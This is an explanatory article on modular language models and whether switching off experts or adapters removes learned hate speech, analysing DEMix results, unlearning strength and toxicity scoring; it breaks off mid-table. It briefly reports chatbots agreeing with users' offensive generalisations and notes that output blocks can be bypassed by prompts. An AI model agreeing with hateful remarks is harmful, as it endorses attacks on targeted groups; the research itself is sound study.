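# Modular language models and the removal of unwanted behaviour after training

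## What a module is and what removal can mean

A modular language model is a text-producing AI system with separate parts that developers can add, replace or switch off after training. Most language models don't have such parts. Training spreads what they learn from a news story, a novel or an abusive forum post across the same billions of numbers, and nobody can identify which ones hold the abuse. Some researchers therefore propose building models in parts, so that a developer whose system produces hate speech could switch off the part responsible instead of training a new system. Whether that works depends on what a part is and what counts as removal.

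### How a language model learns

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a model that gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the words "So long and thanks for". To write, the program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

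The model's parameters are the numbers that determine those probabilities. In training, the program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Pretraining repeats this step over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, chosen set, such as questions paired with good answers.

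Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information between positions in the text, so the prediction after "she" can draw on a name twenty words earlier. Feedforward layers then transform the result at each position separately. In large models the feedforward layers hold most of the parameters (about 90% in Google's PaLM), and designers of modular models usually split up these layers.

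Suppose a developer trains a language model on news, novels, computer code and the archive of a forum whose members abuse an ethnic minority. In ordinary training, learning from the forum posts changes the same parameters as learning from the novels. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) call this dense training, meaning that training updates every parameter to reduce the error on all of the data.

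### Experts, routers and adapters

A module is a part of a model, with its own parameters, that developers can switch on, switch off or replace separately. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) describes modular networks in terms of their modules, a routing function that selects which modules are active, and an aggregation function that combines their outputs. Such a network can also have parameters that all the modules share, and these remain when a developer removes a module.

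The best-known design is the mixture of experts. It replaces a feedforward layer with several parallel copies, called experts, each with its own parameters. If *h* is the list of numbers that represents a token on its way through the model, the layer computes

output = g₁(h)·E₁(h) + g₂(h)·E₂(h) + … + gₙ(h)·Eₙ(h)

where E₁ to Eₙ are the experts and the weights g₁ to gₙ come from a small component called the router. Usually the router sets all but one or two weights to zero, so the model can have many more parameters without much more computation per token. Saving computation is the usual reason for building one.

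Removing one expert from a standard mixture of experts won't necessarily remove an unwanted behaviour. The router learns which expert to use for each input as the rest of the model trains, and the training goal rewards good prediction and an even workload, neither of which makes the forum's abuse collect in one expert. Developers can instead fix the routing by hand, as Gururangan and colleagues did when they sent each training document to an expert according to where it came from.

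An adapter is a smaller kind of module, a set of added parameters that developers train while the original model (the base model) stays fixed. One common type adds the product of two thin tables to a large table of the base model's parameters. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin tables of width 8 have 65,536 in total, or about 0.4% as many. Detaching the adapter restores the base model exactly, so it is guaranteed to remove anything that only the adapter learned, but it removes nothing the base model had already learned. If the forum was in the pretraining text, detaching an adapter trained later leaves the forum's influence in place.

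### Loss and perplexity

Most experiments on removing modules measure how well the model predicts text. The loss for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82 nats, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A mean loss of 3.0 nats gives a perplexity of e³·⁰, or about 20, the same as if the model guessed evenly among 20 tokens every time. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

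Now suppose that the developer switches off a module and perplexity on unseen forum posts rises from 20 to 30, which is a rise in loss of 0.4 nats per token. The model predicts the forum less well, but the developer cannot tell from this figure what the model has lost. In a post of 20 tokens, one of them a slur, if the loss on the slur alone goes from 2 nats to 10, the average rises by 8/20, or 0.4. The average also rises by 0.4 if every token becomes slightly harder to predict because the model has lost the forum's nicknames, running jokes and layout. In that case, the slur is only about a third less probable than before. Perplexity is also calculated on text that people wrote, so it does not measure what the model itself writes when someone gives it a prompt.

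### Why a source is not a behaviour

A removable module requires a way to decide which text trains it. A convenient way is to group text by domain, meaning its source or subject. Gururangan and colleagues grouped text by source, and their eight training domains included US court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. They acknowledge that the definition of a domain is debated, but a source label is easy to get and is a good guide to how the text will read.

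Even so, sources overlap. When Gururangan and colleagues used their trained model to estimate which of the eight domains its Reddit test text belonged to, the result was about 80% Reddit, 11% general web pages and 8% news. The hateful forum would be mixed in the same way, because its members also discuss football and car repairs. Court opinions quote threats, novels contain bigots, and news stories report what was said at a rally. Removing the forum's module would therefore remove what it had learned about car repairs, but not what other modules had learned from threats in their own training text.

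*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a deeper difficulty. A developer can take identifiable documents out of a training set, but a general pattern that the model has assembled from many documents isn't located in any particular one. The paper gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still generate images that resemble the character, because people's own photographs in the training data happened to include it. Contempt for a minority is surely spread at least as widely through a language model's training data.

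### Hate speech and toxicity

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines hate speech by its target, as communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are, for example their religion, ethnicity or gender. It adds that international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech.

Toxicity is different from hate speech and more loosely defined. The usual definition comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Swearing at a referee is toxic but isn't hate speech. A detector of rudeness may well miss hate speech that is politely worded, such as a courteous paragraph arguing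 that an ethnic group should lose the vote.

A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely readers are to find a text toxic. According to Perspective's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would call the comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject that reading in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a data set that was half toxic, unlike any real collection of comments, and the scores do not measure agreement among readers, severity or how common toxic text is. It seems safer to treat the score as a rough ranking. Researchers commonly turn it into a yes or no by picking a cut-off, and often do not report the cut-off they used.

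The errors matter for anyone using toxicity to measure hate. Hartmann and colleagues collect evidence that Perspective misses implicit hate speech, which depends on background knowledge, and that it labels replies as hateful when they oppose hatred. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Perspective also offers a separate score for attacks on identity, which comes closer to measuring hate speech, but many studies use the general toxicity score.

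Scores from different years are also hard to compare, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without version numbers. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of text openings for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Comparisons between models scored at the same time in one study are less affected by this problem than comparisons across studies. Rescoring old outputs will soon be impossible, because Jigsaw will end the service after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

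### Two meanings of exposure

"Exposure to harmful content" can mean that a model was trained on the content or that a user sees it on the screen. Gururangan and colleagues use the first sense when they write of domains the model "has been exposed to during training". They mean that hateful text in the training data changed the model's parameters.

Bogen and colleagues point out that suppressing outputs does not amount to removing training data, and that removing training data does not guarantee clean outputs. The developer with the forum-trained model could put a good filter on its output, and users would then see little abuse even though the model had still been trained on the forum. A second developer could leave out the forum altogether and still have a model that writes something vile when a user asks for it, because the model can combine the insults in novels with the opinions in news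 reports. A rise in perplexity on forum text is therefore mainly evidence about what the model has kept from training, while a lower toxicity score on its answers is evidence about what users read.

### Three strengths of removal

Suppose that the forum-trained model has a perplexity of 20 on unseen forum posts, and that a second model, trained on the same text minus the forum, has a perplexity of 32 on those posts. (Both figures are invented.) Removing unwanted text before training is called data filtering, and the second model is a filtered model. It shows how the model would have turned out if it had never been trained on the forum.

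The weakest result is **suppressed output**. The developer fine-tunes the model to decline certain requests, or has another program block abusive answers. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for making language models forget, classes such methods as suppression because they don't aim to remove the material, which the model may still encode. A blocking program leaves the model unchanged, so perplexity on forum posts stays at exactly 20. Anyone who finds a prompt that gets past the block, or obtains a copy of the model without it, can get the forum's abuse in full. Suppression may still be enough for a chat service whose operator controls all access to the model, and *SoK* allows that it can be enough for harmful knowledge, while data protection law may require real removal.

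An ability can also be **lost but quickly relearned**. Perplexity on forum posts is now 32, and no prompt brings out the forum's style. But after fine-tuning on a few hundred posts, the model's perplexity drops almost to 20, while the filtered model needs far more text to reach that level. Researchers call this brief retraining a relearning test. It can expose a difference that doesn't show in ordinary outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate a filtered model's outputs almost perfectly, and it still relearned the missing material much faster than the filtered model did. This weakness matters most when a developer publishes a model's parameters, because then anyone can retrain it.

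The strongest of the three is a model that **behaves like a filtered model**, both in its outputs and in how slowly it relearns the removed ability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the ideal as one where restoring an ability takes about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it.

A removal method meant to make a model match a filtered one can go too far. The filtered model reads forum posts fairly well, because they are in English and much of what they say appears elsewhere. A method that raises perplexity on those posts to 5,000 has damaged the model's handling of ordinary English in that setting, rather than removing the forum more thoroughly. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) notes that such excessive forgetting can reveal that the text was in the training data.

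The overshoot is common in gradient ascent, which runs training backwards to make chosen text less probable. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared methods on TOFU, a standard test of forgetting, by measuring the gap between each method's predictions and those of the retrained model. The gap was 0.7 to 1.2 for gradient ascent and a gentler variant, and about 0.1 for methods that try to restore earlier predictions. Ren and colleagues list gradient ascent under removal because that is its aim, but *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* lists it under suppression, so a method's aim is a poor guide to which strength it reaches.

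The filtered model is the standard for removal because it shows what the model would be like if it had never trained on the forum. It is not the safest possible model, since it can still produce hate speech from what remains in its training data, and a determined person can teach it what was filtered out. *DETER* (2026) reports that actively suppressing a subject during pretraining, compared with filtering alone, makes it harder to teach the model that subject afterwards.

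Switching off a module takes its parameters out of use, which a filter on the output does not do, but this does not by itself determine how strong the removal is. If the forum posts also trained the attention layers, those layers stay in the model. Gururangan and colleagues state that removing an expert from their model does not guarantee that the model has fully forgotten the domain.

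## The argument for modular language models and what it assumes

In 2021 Gururangan and colleagues argued for building language models from parts. They objected to ordinary, dense training on three grounds. First, the text that is easiest to collect dominates the training data, so the model performs worse on rarer kinds. Second, updating all the parameters takes more computation as models grow. Third, the finished model is hard to change. Training it further on new text risks damaging what it learned from the old text, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and a developer who learns that the training data contained hate speech has no simple way to remove its influence on the model.

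They concluded that language models should have parts that developers can mix, add or remove after training. Mixing parts helps with text that belongs to several domains, adding a part brings in a new domain, and removing a part takes an unwanted domain out of use.

The argument for adding parts is much stronger than the argument for removing them. If a developer trains only the new part and leaves every other parameter alone, the old model is intact and cannot have forgotten anything. There is no equally simple argument that removal works, because the parameters that all the parts share have already learned from the unwanted text.

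### The need to adapt quickly

Gururangan and colleagues write that the need to adapt models rapidly after training "has been broadly advocated for language systems" and cite two papers from earlier in 2021.

One of them, *Mind the Gap* by Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), measured how fast a language model goes out of date. The researchers trained pairs of models of the same size on equal amounts of text. One model's training text stopped in September 2017, while the other's included articles from 2018 and 2019. They then tested how well both models predicted unseen articles from those two years. The older model's perplexity was 6% higher on one collection of news, 16% higher on another, and 8% higher on abstracts of scientific papers. The gap grew as the articles got later. Even an out-of-date model with 60% more parameters was worse at predicting articles from late 2019 than the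 smaller up-to-date one. Words that had only recently become common, such as "Novichok", were especially hard to predict, with a perplexity of about 110 against 22 for all words.

Lazaridou and colleagues then continued training the older model, taking a few steps on new articles as they arrived. This more than closed the gap on the scientific abstracts, but on each news collection it closed only about a fifth of it, and the model got worse at predicting older text. That loss is the forgetting that Gururangan and colleagues hope to avoid by adding parts. Another result favours small, separate updates. Changing only the model's bias terms (constants added inside each layer) worked nearly as well as changing all the parameters, although bias terms make up less than 0.1% of them. A developer who kept the old constants could undo the update by restoring them, much as one detaches an adapter.

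*Mind the Gap* is about giving a model new knowledge. It calls for "adaptive" models and mentions external memories and direct editing of stored facts as promising routes. It does not test whether a model can lose something it learned in its original training. The paper also warns that continual updates could feed a model prejudiced material. That is a reason to want removable updates, though the paper doesn't propose any.

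The other paper is closer to hate speech. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) describe three ways a chatbot can do harm. It can produce offensive text, go along with a user's offensive statement, or give dangerous advice in an emergency. To measure the first, they gave five chatbots 180 conversation openings in each of four settings and ran three automatic detectors on the replies. Depending on the chatbot, at least one detector flagged between 1% and 13% of the replies to friendly openings, and between 19% and 44% of the replies to offensive ones. They also presented the chatbots with insulting generalisations in slightly different wordings. One chatbot agreed when told that women are "usually" foolish, but mildly disagreed when the same sentence began with "I think".

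Dinan and colleagues want adaptable systems because values change, sometimes within weeks. "Go out and meet your friends" was good advice until the Covid-19 pandemic, when following it would have broken the law in most countries. They add that developers cannot retrain a large model from scratch for every safety problem. The rapidly adaptable techniques they recommend are fine-tuning, putting a few examples in the prompt, steering the choice of words as the model writes, and looking up information in an outside source. None of these removes anything from the model. The paper tests how chatbots misbehave but not how well any technique corrects them, so its recommendations rest on other people's research.

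The pandemic example also counts somewhat against removable modules. A developer can switch off only what somebody set apart before training, and in 2019 nobody would have set apart advice to see one's friends. Fine-tuning and similar methods are better suited to unforeseen changes because they work on a model that is already trained. Modules suit harms that a developer can name in advance. Hate speech is partly such a harm, although new slurs appear and old words change meaning.

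### Harmful text in the training data

Gururangan and colleagues cite two other works for the harm itself. One, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), examined the web pages that OpenAI had used to train GPT-2 and a public imitation of that collection. Perspective API rated 4.3% of the documents in OpenAI's collection as toxic and 2.1% of those in the imitation. At least 63,000 documents in GPT-2's training data had been shared on banned or restricted Reddit forums. The paper also showed that models could produce toxic text from harmless prompts, and it asked whether further training could ever make a model fully "forget" toxic training text. Under the 2021 modular proposal, the developer instead arranges the forgetting in advance.

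Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, explain why web text contains so much of this material. Internet users are younger and richer than the world's population, harassment drives some groups off popular sites, and developers' filters remove more of those groups' writing. As a result, they argue, white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in English training data than among the public. They recommend choosing and documenting training text carefully, and collecting no more than developers have budgeted to document. This would keep hateful text out of the model altogether, whereas the modular proposal trains on it and isolates it in a separate module.

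Training on unwanted text can still make sense if some uses need it. Gururangan and colleagues describe domains that are unwanted when the model is in use, particularly in public products. If the part of the model trained on such text can be switched off, a company could run one model as a public chatbot without that part and as a tool for content moderators with it. If the company instead kept the text out of the chatbot's training data, it would need a second model for the moderators. This advantage depends on the text's effects being confined to the removable part.

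### What engineering theory predicts

The idea that complex systems benefit from separate parts is much older than language models. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 pieces each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart every time he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, so he loses only a few minutes' work when he is interrupted. With a 1% chance of interruption as each piece goes in, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

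The paper's more useful idea for removing unwanted behaviour is near-decomposability. A system is nearly decomposable if the elements within each part affect one another strongly and the parts affect one another only weakly. Simon's example is a building with well-insulated walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. For each degree of difference in temperature, heat flows much faster between cubicles that share a partition than between cubicles separated by a wall. Each room therefore settles at its own temperature within a few hours, almost independently of the others, while the whole building takes several days to reach nearly the same temperature.

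So weak connections can spread something everywhere given enough time, and training a language model takes a very large number of steps. The comparison is loose, and Simon warned that analogies between different kinds of system can mislead. Still, it is a reason to measure how much passes between modules over a whole training run rather than rely on how separate they look in a diagram. In Simon's account of the economy, most industries interact strongly with only a few others, but consumption is an exception because it is tied to nearly all of them. The attention layers are similarly connected in a model like that of Gururangan and colleagues, because every expert works on what those layers produce.

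The benefit of modules also depends on the criteria for dividing the system, as Parnas (1972) concluded in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*. Parnas divided the same small program in two ways. The conventional division followed the order in which the program did its work. In the other, which did better, each module concealed a design decision, such as how the program stored its text, so that a programmer could change the decision later without rewriting the other modules. By that standard, a module's boundary should follow whatever the developer expects to change. If that is hateful output, a division into Reddit comments, news and court opinions puts the boundaries in the wrong place, even if the labels are convenient.

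A programmer can conceal a decision in this way because people write the code on both sides of the boundary. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley and colleagues (2015) argue that machine learning makes strict boundaries hard to enforce. Developers use it when they cannot write the desired behaviour as rules, and the weight each input receives in training depends on all the other inputs. Adding an input, removing one or changing what it usually contains can therefore change the right weight for every other input. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". One remedy they suggest is to keep several models isolated and combine their outputs. Combining them still creates a dependence, because improving one model can make the whole system less accurate if its remaining mistakes coincide more often with those of the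 others.

Sculley and colleagues give a reason to expect that removing a module would cause trouble, but they don't measure how much. The amount surely depends on the design. Experts trained side by side, with shared layers between them, have far more opportunity to become entangled than experts trained separately.

### Four premises

To get from these arguments to the claim that removing a module removes hate speech, four things have to be true:

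1. **Source:** the unwanted behaviour comes from an identifiable part of the training data.
2. **Labelling:** developers can label that part before training.
3. **Containment:** what the labelled text teaches the model stays in its module.
4. **Remainder:** what is left neither reproduces the behaviour nor lacks something the model needs.

Gururangan and colleagues ask a more modest question and do not set out their case in this form. They test whether a model with one expert switched off resembles a model that never trained on that expert's domain, which requires only the premises about labelling and containment. The other two premises are needed when the aim is to change what users read. *Efficient Hierarchical Domain Adaptation for Pretrained Language Models* (2021), a paper on adapters that cites their work, goes further and suggests that modular components could make a model's output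 less toxic, but it leaves the attempt to future work.

Some harmful behaviour does not come from harmful text, which is the best reason to doubt the **source** premise. A chatbot that answers a hateful statement with "I agree with you!" is using ordinary friendly words, and they do harm because of what it is replying to. Dinan and colleagues consider it too simplistic to look for causes only in the data. They describe an earlier chatbot, trained on filtered conversations, that was less offensive but still sometimes responded aggressively to abuse. The prompt also has a large influence. In tests of *GLaM* (2021), a large mixture of experts, the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed the toxicity of the prompts. The premise is more plausible for a chatbot that is offensive without provocation, which Dinan and colleagues think better data and modelling choices might fix.

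Researchers can test this assumption by training similar models with and without the suspect text and comparing what they write. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) did this with filtered web text in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* and found that the filtered models were less likely to produce harmful text. Any harmful behaviour that remains in a filtered model would probably also remain after removing a module that held the text that was filtered out.

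Labelling can miss hateful text and flag harmless text. Dinan and colleagues tested three detectors on 500 chat messages that people had marked as safe or unsafe. A list of offensive words caught 7% of the unsafe messages, Perspective API 35%, and a classifier built for conversations 49%. About 30% of the messages flagged by the conversation classifier were safe. The messages came from conversations in which people were trying to provoke a chatbot, so they were probably harder to judge than most web pages.

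Bender and colleagues discuss a widely used list of about 400 banned words that could lead to the opposite error. Most concern sex, some are racist slurs or white supremacist terms, and one is "twink", a word common in gay men's online communities. A developer who sorted text with this list could put those communities' writing in the same module as that of white supremacists. Labelling text by its source avoids this mistake, though the problem of overlapping sources remains. Researchers can find out how accurate the labels must be for a given method by deliberately mislabelling a known share of the data and measuring how much less effective removal becomes.

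Shared parameters are the main threat to **containment**. Labelling text by source does little without separate parameters, as Gehman and colleagues' tests of CTRL show. CTRL is an ordinary densely trained model that can imitate a chosen source when its prompt begins with that source's marker. With no other prompt, the Wikipedia setting was clearly less toxic than the other models they tested. But given non-toxic openings and 25 attempts at each, it produced at least one toxic continuation for 44% of them, compared with 50% for the setting that imitates general web pages.

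The Wikipedia setting is the same model with a different marker, according to Gehman and colleagues' account of their method, although they describe it as trained only on Wikipedia. It therefore retained everything CTRL had learned from the rest of its training data, which makes the result weak evidence about models trained on clean text. The result does show that a model can be trained with source labels throughout and still fail to keep what it learned from each source separate.

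Separate modules should do better than markers, but how much better is an open question. A good test compares the model after removal with a filtered model, first on the removed text and then in a relearning test. Continuing research on the problem includes *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), on localising knowledge so that developers can remove it, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026).

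The two requirements of the **remainder** premise conflict. A module trained on hateful text will hold much of the model's information about hatred, including which words are slurs and which apparent compliments are insults. A chatbot needs some of that information to recognise hateful remarks from users, which is why Dinan and colleagues recommend improving chatbots' understanding of language. Removing the module might therefore make a chatbot more likely to agree with a bigoted remark. Dinan and colleagues also cite research in which popular methods of reducing toxic output made models less useful to marginalised groups.

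If the module were enlarged to cover indirect and politely worded hatred, removing it would take away more of what the model needs. A narrower module would leave more of the hatred in the rest of the model. To test for both problems adequately, researchers would need to try to elicit hate speech from the reduced model and score what it writes. They would also need to check whether it can still recognise hate speech and write well about the people hate speech attacks, including in their dialects.

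## Removal compared with retraining: the DEMix experiment

Gururangan and colleagues tested containment by switching off one expert and comparing the model's performance on text from that expert's domain with that of a model trained without the domain's data.

### One expert for each domain

DEMix, short for "domain expert mixture", replaces every feedforward layer of an ordinary transformer with eight parallel experts, one for each training domain. Each expert is as large as the original layer. All eight domains share the same attention layers and embeddings (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers).

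During training, a document's label determines which expert processes it. Every token of a court opinion goes through the legal expert in every layer, so in the formula for a mixture of experts, the weight *g* is 1 for the legal expert and 0 for the other seven. Training adjusts the legal expert and the shared parameters to predict the opinion better. The legal expert therefore learns only from court opinions, while the attention layers learn from all eight domains.

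The researchers divided their graphics processors equally among the domains, so each domain supplied the same amount of training text. The collections differed greatly in size, with about 25 billion words of Reddit comments but only 0.7 billion of newswire sentences.

In the smallest model, which the paper labels "125M parameters per GPU", each token passes through about 125 million of the model's 512 million parameters. Those totals imply roughly 55 million parameters in each expert and 70 million shared across all domains. More than half of the parameters that process a Reddit comment were therefore also trained on the other seven domains. In the largest model, shared parameters make up a little over a third of those that process a token.

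Models with this design predicted text at least as well as densely trained ones. Averaged over the eight domains, the smallest DEMix model had a perplexity of 17.8, against 19.9 for a dense model that also saw equal amounts of each domain. At the largest size the figures were 13.4 and 13.6, so the advantage had nearly gone. DEMix does need more memory, because its largest model has 7 billion parameters in total and the dense one has 1.3 billion.

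For comparison, the researchers trained models with GShard, a standard mixture of experts with a learned router. At the smallest size, GShard predicted the training domains slightly better, with a perplexity of 17.2. However, its router spread the text of every domain across all the experts, so it had no Reddit expert to switch off.

### How the model weights its experts

Once the model is in use, text usually arrives without a label and may belong to several domains. DEMix therefore runs the text through the model once with each expert and uses Bayes' rule to work out how much to trust each one:

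weight of expert *j* = (probability of the text so far under *j* × prior weight of *j*) ÷ (the sum of that product over all experts)

The prior weight is the model's estimate, before it processes the text, of how likely the text is to come from domain *j*. The model predicts the next token by averaging the experts' predictions with these weights. The calculation adds no parameters, so there is no router to train.

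Suppose there are only two experts, one for Reddit and one for news, each with a prior weight of 0.5. The text so far is the start of a comment about a football match. The Reddit expert assigns this text a probability of 0.0004, and the news expert assigns it 0.0001. Multiplying each probability by the prior weight gives 0.0002 and 0.00005. The Reddit expert's weight is then 0.0002 ÷ (0.0002 + 0.00005), or 0.8, and the news expert's is 0.2.

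Two words that might come next are "lmao" and "game". The Reddit expert gives "lmao" a probability of 0.05 and the news expert gives it 0.001, so the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.001, or about 0.040. The Reddit expert gives "game" a probability of 0.10 and the news expert gives it 0.08, which combine to 0.096.

If the developer switches off the Reddit expert, the sum runs over the remaining experts only, and the weight of the news expert rises from 0.2 to 1. The probability of "lmao" falls from 0.040 to 0.001, which raises the loss on that word from 3.2 to 6.9 nats. The probability of "game" falls only from 0.096 to 0.08, and the loss rises from 2.3 to 2.5 nats. Removal has a large effect on words that were likely only under the Reddit expert and a small effect on words that were likely under both experts. Removal changes no parameters and requires no training, and the developer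 can reverse it at any time.

The weights tend to become lopsided in longer texts, because the probabilities multiply. An expert that gives every token 10% more probability than its rival is ahead by a factor of about 14,000 after 100 tokens. Gururangan and colleagues found that usually only a few experts had much weight.

The removal test used prior weights set in advance from 100 passages of sample text from the domain under test. A chatbot would have no such sample of what its next user will write, but this probably matters little. On eight collections that the smallest model had not trained on, average perplexity was 21.4 with prior weights set in advance and 21.9 with prior weights that the model updated as it read.

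### Results in eight domains

The researchers ran the removal test on the smallest model only. They switched off the expert for each domain and measured perplexity on unseen text from that domain. They also trained filtered models from scratch, each without data from one domain. Training a model of this size took 32 processors about 48 hours, and removable experts are meant to avoid such retraining.

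The first three columns of figures below are perplexities from the version of the paper published in 2022 at NAACL, a language processing conference. They match those in the 2021 version. The last column is calculated from them and gives the rise in perplexity after removal as a share of the difference between the full model and the filtered one.

| Domain | All experts on | Domain's expert off | Filtered model | Share of gap closed |
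|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire sentences | 13.7 | 25.5 | 30.4 | 71% |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 | 69% |
| US court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 87% |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 | 65% |
| Web pages (WebText) | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 | 142% |
| News articles (RealNews) | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 128% |
| Reddit comments | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 79% |
| Amazon reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 82% |
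| Average | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 | 83% |

On average, switching off the expert raised perplexity by 10.3, and never training on the domain raised it by 12.4, so removal closed about 83% of the gap. (The paper elsewhere gives 17.8 instead of 18.2 for what seems to be the same model with the same weighting. Using that figure would make the share 84%.)

The average somewhat overstates how closely removal matched the filtered model, because the two domains where removal went past that model offset the six where it fell short. Across those six combined, removal closed 77% of the gap.

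Removing the Reddit expert raised the loss on Reddit text by 0.33 nats per token, out of a gap of 0.40 between the full model and the filtered one. The remaining 0.07 nats add up over a whole text, so a typical Reddit comment of 20 tokens is still about four times as probable under the model with its Reddit expert off as under the filtered model. If that difference is not due to chance, it most likely comes from the shared parameters, the only remaining part of the model that had trained on Reddit.

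### Why removal overshot on web pages and news

Gururangan and colleagues conjecture from the results for web pages and news that most of what the model learns about a domain ends up in that domain's expert. This may well be right, but the overshoot is weak evidence for it, because the way they built the filtered models could also have produced the overshoot.

The filtered models trained on the seven remaining domains and an eighth made up of out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. The researchers added the books because their computing cluster assigned processors in groups of eight. Each filtered model therefore had eight experts, while the model with an expert switched off had seven.

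Old books may be a fair substitute for web pages. When Gururangan and colleagues separately added a Gutenberg expert to a finished DEMix model, they started from a copy of the existing expert that fitted the books best, which was the one for web pages. Leaving out web pages also raised perplexity by only 4.5, compared with 22.5 for Amazon reviews, because much of what web pages contain also appears in other domains. So even a small benefit from training on the books could have been enough to put the filtered model ahead.

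The same substitution affects the other six domains. If the books helped those filtered models too, models trained on seven domains alone would have had higher perplexities, and removal would have closed less of the gap than the table suggests. Retraining without any replacement text would show whether the books helped.

Chance could also explain the overshoot, since the paper reports only one training run for each model. Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, later trained DEMix eight times at this size to compare it with a design that has no shared parameters. DEMix's average perplexity was again 18.2, with a standard deviation of 0.82 between runs, or about 4.5%. If perplexity on a single domain varies by a similar percentage, two separately trained models will often differ by about 6%. The overshoots on web pages and news are both about 7%, as is the shortfall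 on Reddit. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the shortfalls on newswire sentences and medical papers, which are 18% or more.

The rise in perplexity when an expert is switched off is more reliable, because both measurements come from the same trained model. The experts clearly hold a large part of the model's information about their domains. Repeated runs would be needed to establish the exact share and whether removal ever has a greater effect than retraining.

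### From Reddit comments to hate speech

None of the eight domains was a collection of hate speech. Reddit is the closest, but switching off its expert leaves in use other experts that learned from harmful text. DEMix's web pages, about 8 million documents, come from the public imitation of OpenAI's collection. Gehman and colleagues found that 2.1% of the documents in that imitation were toxic, so the web-page expert probably learned from about 170,000 toxic documents. A developer worried about Reddit would have no reason to switch that expert off.

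Estimates of the amount of toxic text vary widely between detectors. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) applied a different toxicity classifier to the same collection and flagged 16.5% of its documents. The classifier also flagged 10.5% of documents in S2ORC, the archive that supplied DEMix's medical and computer science papers. A tenth of research papers are unlikely to be toxic in any ordinary sense, so many of these are probably false alarms. Whichever detector is more accurate, no single DEMix expert was trained on all the abusive text.

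The removal test did not measure the toxicity of text the model generated, and the rise in perplexity on Reddit comments may not mean that the model got worse at predicting insults. Gururangan and colleagues warn that, because of the shared parameters, DEMix models may still produce harmful text after an expert is removed. They call for research on how likely this is.

The DEMix researchers did not run a relearning test either. The roughly 70 million shared parameters were all trained on Reddit and may well retain something that makes Reddit easy to relearn.

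The table also doesn't show how removing an expert affects other kinds of text. For example, it gives the perplexity on web pages with the web-page expert off, but not on news or court opinions. The harm could be considerable for text that has no expert of its own. The largest DEMix model relied mainly on the web-page expert when it processed commercial contracts and computer code, two kinds of text outside its training domains. A developer who switched that expert off to get rid of abusive pages might also make the model worse at contracts.

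The experiment does not show whether removal works as well in larger models. The largest DEMix model has a smaller shared portion, which gives some reason to expect cleaner removal. But the largest densely trained model predicted web pages, news and Reddit comments better than a DEMix model that used only the matching expert. The researchers suggest that varied domains like these benefit from sharing parameters. Separating these domains may therefore harm prediction more as models grow.

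### Domains of very unequal size

The equal division of training text may be the condition that matters most for hate speech. Gururangan and colleagues assumed that every domain had enough text to give its expert the same amount of training, and left rare domains to future work.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, the 2026 paper that proposes a method called GRAM, tests DEMix without that balance. The data set was Simple Stories, about 2 million short children's stories written by a language model, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each had their own expert. A fifth expert, the core expert, handled the other 44 topics.

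*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* measures performance as a compute ratio. The researchers find the point in an ordinary model's training when it predicted a text as well as the tested model does, then divide the compute used up to that point by the total. A ratio of 1 means the tested model predicts the text as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and a ratio of 0.25 means it does only as well as the ordinary model did a quarter of the way through training.

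| Compute ratio | Core topics | Special topics kept | Special topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

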